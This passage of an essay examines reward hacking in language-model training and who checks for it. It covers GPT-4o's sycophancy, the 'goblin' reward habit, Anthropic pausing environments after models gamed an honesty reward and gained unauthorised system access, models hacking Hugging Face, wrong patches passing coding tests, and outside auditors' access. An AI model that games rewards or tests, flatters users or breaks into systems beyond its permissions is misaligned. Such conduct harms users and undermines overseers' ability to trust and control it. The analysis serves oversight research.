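The argument does not show how soon the balance would break. One human label may settle many similar cases, and it is often easier to recognise a trick than to invent one. Many hacks are also clear-cut. A language model can probably already recognise that a program which supplies its own tests has not solved the problem, so the judge only needs to be prompted to check for this. Adversarial training is likely to help a good deal with such hacks, but it can do much less when people have not yet decided what they want.

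### A right of appeal

Some hacking happens simply because the task is impossible, for instance when a file is missing, and cheating may be the only way to earn reward. One speculative design would let the agent appeal instead. It could stop and report that the task is impossible, that the instructions are ambiguous or that the verifier is wrong. It would have to attach evidence that others can check, or a precise question whose answer would let it continue. A separate verifier would rule on the appeal and pass doubtful cases to more expensive verifiers and finally to a person. If the appeal succeeded, the failed attempt would not count.

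To discourage exaggeration, the agent also states a probability $p$ that its appeal will succeed. It then pays a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if the appeal succeeds and $p^2$ if it fails, a rule known as the Brier score. If the true chance is $c$, the expected penalty is

$$c\,(1-p)^2 + (1-c)\,p^2$$

which is lowest when $p = c$. An agent with a 30% chance pays 0.21 on average if it says 30%, and 0.57 if it says 90%.

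An agent that reports honest probabilities can still file pointless appeals. Suppose it expects to fail, and a successful appeal would save it one point. If the appeal has probability $c$ of succeeding, the agent gains $c$ points on average, while the expected penalty for an honest estimate is $c(1-c)$, which is always smaller. At these weights, even an appeal with a 5% chance is worth filing. Developers would have to penalize failed appeals more heavily, but a large penalty would also deter good ones.

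An agent that can earn the reward by cheating has an incentive not to appeal, since it can only lose by doing so. Developers could interrupt random attempts and require the agent to give a probability, or plant tasks they know to be impossible. But the agent might learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only on those. It might also delete a file and then report it missing, so the verifier needs its own record of which files existed at the start.

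The score is also weak because it compares the agent's estimate with the verifier's ruling, which may be wrong. If a certain argument misleads the verifier, a well-calibrated agent will use that argument with confidence. Learning to predict the rulings also teaches the agent where the verifier makes mistakes. Random checks by people would limit this, and appeals would at least direct those people to broken tasks and unclear instructions.

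### Where outside information has to enter

A model's check adds something when the checker has information that the training reward does not already use, such as the correct answer, the results of hidden tests, a recording of what the robot did, or better knowledge of the subject. Four checkers add very little if they all accept the same confident phrase. More computing power may help a checker use the information it has, but it does not supply what is missing.

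The fact has to concern the policy's current behaviour, where the new exploits are. If developers retrain the verifier, they also need examples of older failures. The amount can be small if the training method uses it well, but no percentage is safe everywhere. One per cent of the answers was nearly enough for grade-school maths, while checking a tenth of the passing programs failed on LeetCode.

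In most of these experiments, the outside information came from an answer key or a program that everyone accepted as correct. Medical answers have no such key. Another model could search thousands of answers for those a doctor most needs to check, but if it makes the same mistakes as the training judge, it will miss the answers that both misjudge. So the doctor would also have to read some answers chosen at random.

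## Who has checked in practice, and what did they miss?

Companies that train language models already use most of the checks described so far, including automatic tests, judge models, user trials and expert reviews of answers. They rarely publish what these checks found or who acted on it. OpenAI has done so for two cases in which a reward had an unintended effect, though it wrote both accounts itself and chose what to include.

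### A reward for approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, several reward signals rate each response, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been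 limiting sycophancy.

The account gives no weights. But as with MeRLa's learned bonus, a second signal with enough weight can give a flattering answer the higher total score even when the main signal scores a frank one higher. A developer who inspects only the main signal will then find nothing wrong with it.

OpenAI checked the new model in several ways before launch. Results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users. The small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, a step known inside the company as a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly identified the problem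 as sycophancy.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback the new reward was based on. A model trained to win users' approval will probably do well in a trial that counts approval, whether or not its answers are good for them. Only the expert testers judged the model by a different standard, which was their own idea of how it should behave.

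People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. But that work was not yet part of the launch process, so no step connected the people who knew what to look for with those who sensed that something was wrong.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of some testers' doubts, even though the tests and the user trial were positive. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The account does not include the names of the people who decided or the number of testers who had doubts.

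After the launch, staff watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days. By Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In effect, the public had completed the testing, and people who used ChatGPT for personal advice had borne the risk.

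### Promises and later evidence

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It would also give more weight to expert testing and put some models through an extra trial with volunteers. OpenAI would improve its tests, including those of how well models follow its Model Spec, the public description of how they should behave. It would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

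OpenAI appears to have kept at least part of this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the evaluations in the recent safety reports for GPT-6.2. They cover failures to follow Model Spec principles and cases where a model misleads users about obstacles to a task. The company also tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to investigate how training contributes to bad behaviour.

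The promise to block a launch is harder to verify. A company can run a test without ever stopping a release because of the results, and outsiders seldom hear about releases that a company held back. OpenAI's second case offers a little more evidence, because it began about six months after the promise and concerned personality.

### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to look for verbal habits. A safety researcher had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked them to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

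Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which made mentions about 78 times as frequent per response with it as without it. Its instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But the habit had also grown from one model to the next, so the investigators suspected that training was strengthening it.

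They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. They looked at how each reward signal had scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs without these words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

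Comparing outputs for the same task is important because goblins might turn up mostly in stories, and stories might earn higher rewards than tax advice. Answers with goblins would then score higher on average even if the word itself had no effect on the reward. Comparing within a task removes that difference, but an answer with a goblin in it is probably also more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a plainer word and score the answer again, much as Michaud and colleagues edited pictures to find out what their reward model responded to. OpenAI reports no such test and does not give the size of the score difference. Its explanation is still convincing, because the words also became more frequent as training with this reward went on.

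The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks that reusing a model's outputs can spread such a habit further. Developers often take answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. If some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, the model learns to mention them more often, and its answers then supply more such examples. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate, which a simple word count could not have shown.

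This made the problem harder to fix. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. Later models can still pick up a habit that a reward taught earlier ones, even after the reward is removed, if the earlier models' answers are still in the training data.

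People again noticed the fault before any test detected it. Users complained, a researcher supplied the words to search for, and employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex spotted the habit immediately. OpenAI acted on the employees' reports by adding an instruction against the habit to the model's prompt. That is some improvement on April 2025, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would delay a release because of such reports, since a stray mention of a goblin is mostly harmless and nobody would expect a company to hold back a model for it.

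The investigators were also lucky that the fault involved a rare word, which a program can count once someone names it. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, the same comparison of pairs could in principle find the cause. But someone would first have to suspect overconfidence, and then a doctor or a judge model would have to decide which answers showed it.

### Reviewing whole environments

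Other published reviews cover training environments, a broader subject than auxiliary rewards. For a language model, an environment consists of a set of tasks, the tools available for them, and a grader that decides the reward. Reviewers can therefore find impossible tasks and misconfigured tools as well as faulty rewards.

The most detailed account from a company is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August 2026. One episode in it involves an auxiliary reward. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits, and changed the training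 environments.

By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained some runs on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its real thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review.

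During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. It does not give a separate rate for reward hacking. Anthropic also acknowledges that some flawed environments go undetected, and the 10% figure does not include those.

Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' correct flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not explain why, but the reviewers may have grown used to false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments have a flaw, and a monitor flags 90 of these along with 180 of the 900 sound ones. Two-thirds of the flags are then false alarms, and a reviewer with a long queue might begin to expect the next one to be false too. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying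 to make the monitors more precise.

A second interruption came in the summer, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. It told Axios that such pauses were meant to give it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the closed-off systems in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). This pause therefore served more to contain the models than to correct their rewards. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others were waiting for a better version of the monitor.

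Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents. To test their effect, it trained a model on 80 real environments known to be open to reward hacking. In simulations, that model attacked other computer systems to complete its tasks, which fits the earlier finding that hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour. Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations. Neither this experiment nor the earlier one shows how much harm arises in ordinary training.

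OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but asked for predictable and verifiable rules instead of "ad hoc decisions" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

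### Coding tasks that accept wrong answers

Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's environments, but many coding tasks are public, along with the tests used to grade answers. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often wrong solutions pass those tests. The main sample came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. It is called "Verified" because 93 Python developers checked it manually before its release.

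For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches that were supposed to be wrong but still pass the project's own tests, and a program applied each patch and ran those tests. At least one such patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks, which Rajan reports as 28.5%. The first attempt passed on nine of these tasks, and on the other five a patch passed only after the model had seen why its earlier ones failed. On R2E-Gym, a collection made for training, a wrong patch passed on 4 of 16 tasks, with only one attempt per task. The whole benchmark audit cost about six dollars in model use.

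The samples are small. Even if the tasks were drawn at random, 14 out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 42%, and the 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. Rajan reads the result as a lower bound, since a stronger attacker might break more tasks. But the measured rate could also be too high. Running the tests confirms that a patch passes, but whether the patch is wrong depends on whether the model followed its instructions, so a patch that was acceptable by accident would count as a successful attack.

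Rajan also compared the scores of 134 published AI systems on these tasks. Among tasks that the developers had rated equally difficult, the systems solved 14 percentage points more of the hackable ones than of the others, and 123 of the 134 did better on the hackable ones. The systems may often be passing with wrong answers. But all 134 attempted the same 49 tasks, so they are not 134 independent tests of this idea. If the 14 hackable tasks are also a little easier in ways that the ratings missed, nearly every system will do better on them. Difficulty clearly matters, because the gap was 26 points before adjusting for it.

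A language model wrote extra tests to repair 11 weak tasks, and a language-model judge decided whether the new tests would block the wrong patches. The judge approved the repairs for 10 tasks, but Rajan looked more closely at eight of these approvals and found that only one was justified. In six cases the new test rejected the correct solution, so training with it would have punished right answers. One of these tests was for a function that converts special characters into HTML codes, and it required the opposite conversion.

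The remedy was to run every new test on the known correct solution before asking the judge. This check rejected 65 of 105 tests. With the check and repeated attempts, the system repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. The nine repairs are likely but not proven, because the judge alone decided whether a new test would catch the wrong patch. Rajan does not claim that training on the repaired tasks gives better models, and nobody has tested this.

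The 93 developers had read these tasks and still let weak tests through. According to Rajan, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the failed tasks. Writing one wrong program and running it is much easier than reading a test suite and imagining every wrong program that would pass it. This fits the results of RubricArmor's attacker.

### What published intentions give a checker

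A checker can use the correct solution to a coding task to see what the tests should accept. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot's general behaviour is a document in which the company states what it wants. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and care. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, which mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

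A document like OpenAI's Model Spec lets outsiders object that a model breaks its developer's commitment, not just that they dislike its behavior. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so anyone who saw GPT-4o encourage an impulsive decision could point out that it was failing by OpenAI's own standard. But the guideline did not prevent the failure, because OpenAI had not turned it into a test that a model had to pass before launch.

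Firm rules are the easiest part to test, because a checker can try to make the model break them. A value such as care requires judgment about each answer, and two reasonable people may disagree about whether a blunt reply shows care. Explanations can help them argue the case but don't settle it. A document of this kind probably won't mention goblins, so a checker could object to goblins in an answer only on general grounds, such as that they distract from it.

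Test results may also differ from behaviour in real use. OpenAI reports a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", which is roughly reasoning about how they are being evaluated. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what the researchers would have guessed. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

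A more basic limit is that these documents describe behaviour, not rewards. An outsider can use the Model Spec to establish that a model flatters people. But to find out that a thumbs-up signal had too much weight, they would need the list of reward signals, their weights, and the scores they gave to particular answers.

### Whether auditors will see the rewards

Six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them independently, and a board committee that oversees the results. As The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, the accord doesn't name the auditors or set detailed technical standards for what they must test.

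The four commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), include monitoring models for alignment during training but do not mention reward signals. The auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor with that task could have visited OpenAI in April 2025 and reported that everything was in order, because OpenAI had run its tests and user trial, and the experts had given their impressions. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and an auditor checking whether existing controls worked could have missed that.

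In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Whether an auditor sees any rewards depends on what each company agrees to. OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations in November 2026. It says their access includes source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI's description does not mention reward functions, but any written as code would be part of the source code, so the organisations may be able to read them.

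One of the four, Apollo Research, comes closest to examining rewards. It plans a report on training incentives, which will assess the claim that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. That question is important, but narrower than whether the rewards match what OpenAI wants. For example, neither GPT-4o's flattery nor the goblin case involved a model working covertly against anyone.

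OpenAI can also limit Apollo's access. It can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, as reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it criticises come from the published announcements. Apollo is at least allowed to explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

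Anthropic has given broader access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot make everything public, and gives training information as an example of what may be commercially sensitive. Details of reward signals would probably count as training information, so METR's staff might see them while the public reads only a conclusion.

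In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and indicate where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore learn what a well-informed outsider thinks, but they cannot check the reasoning. The same conflict is likely to arise over rewards, because information that a company regards as a trade secret can also be what someone needs to judge the risk. One person familiar with past dealings described this problem in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

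According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to go further when a model has caused a serious incident. They would be able to run the model, analyse its training data and try to trace the behaviour to its causes in training. OpenAI's staff did essentially this with the goblins. Investigators would then see the rewards, but only after something had gone wrong and somebody had noticed.

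Time is a further constraint. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident and had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgment and reliability. Anthropic's own reviewers could not keep up with its new training environments in the spring of 2026. A visiting team of six would be able to examine only a few rewards, and would depend on the company's staff or another model to suggest where to look.
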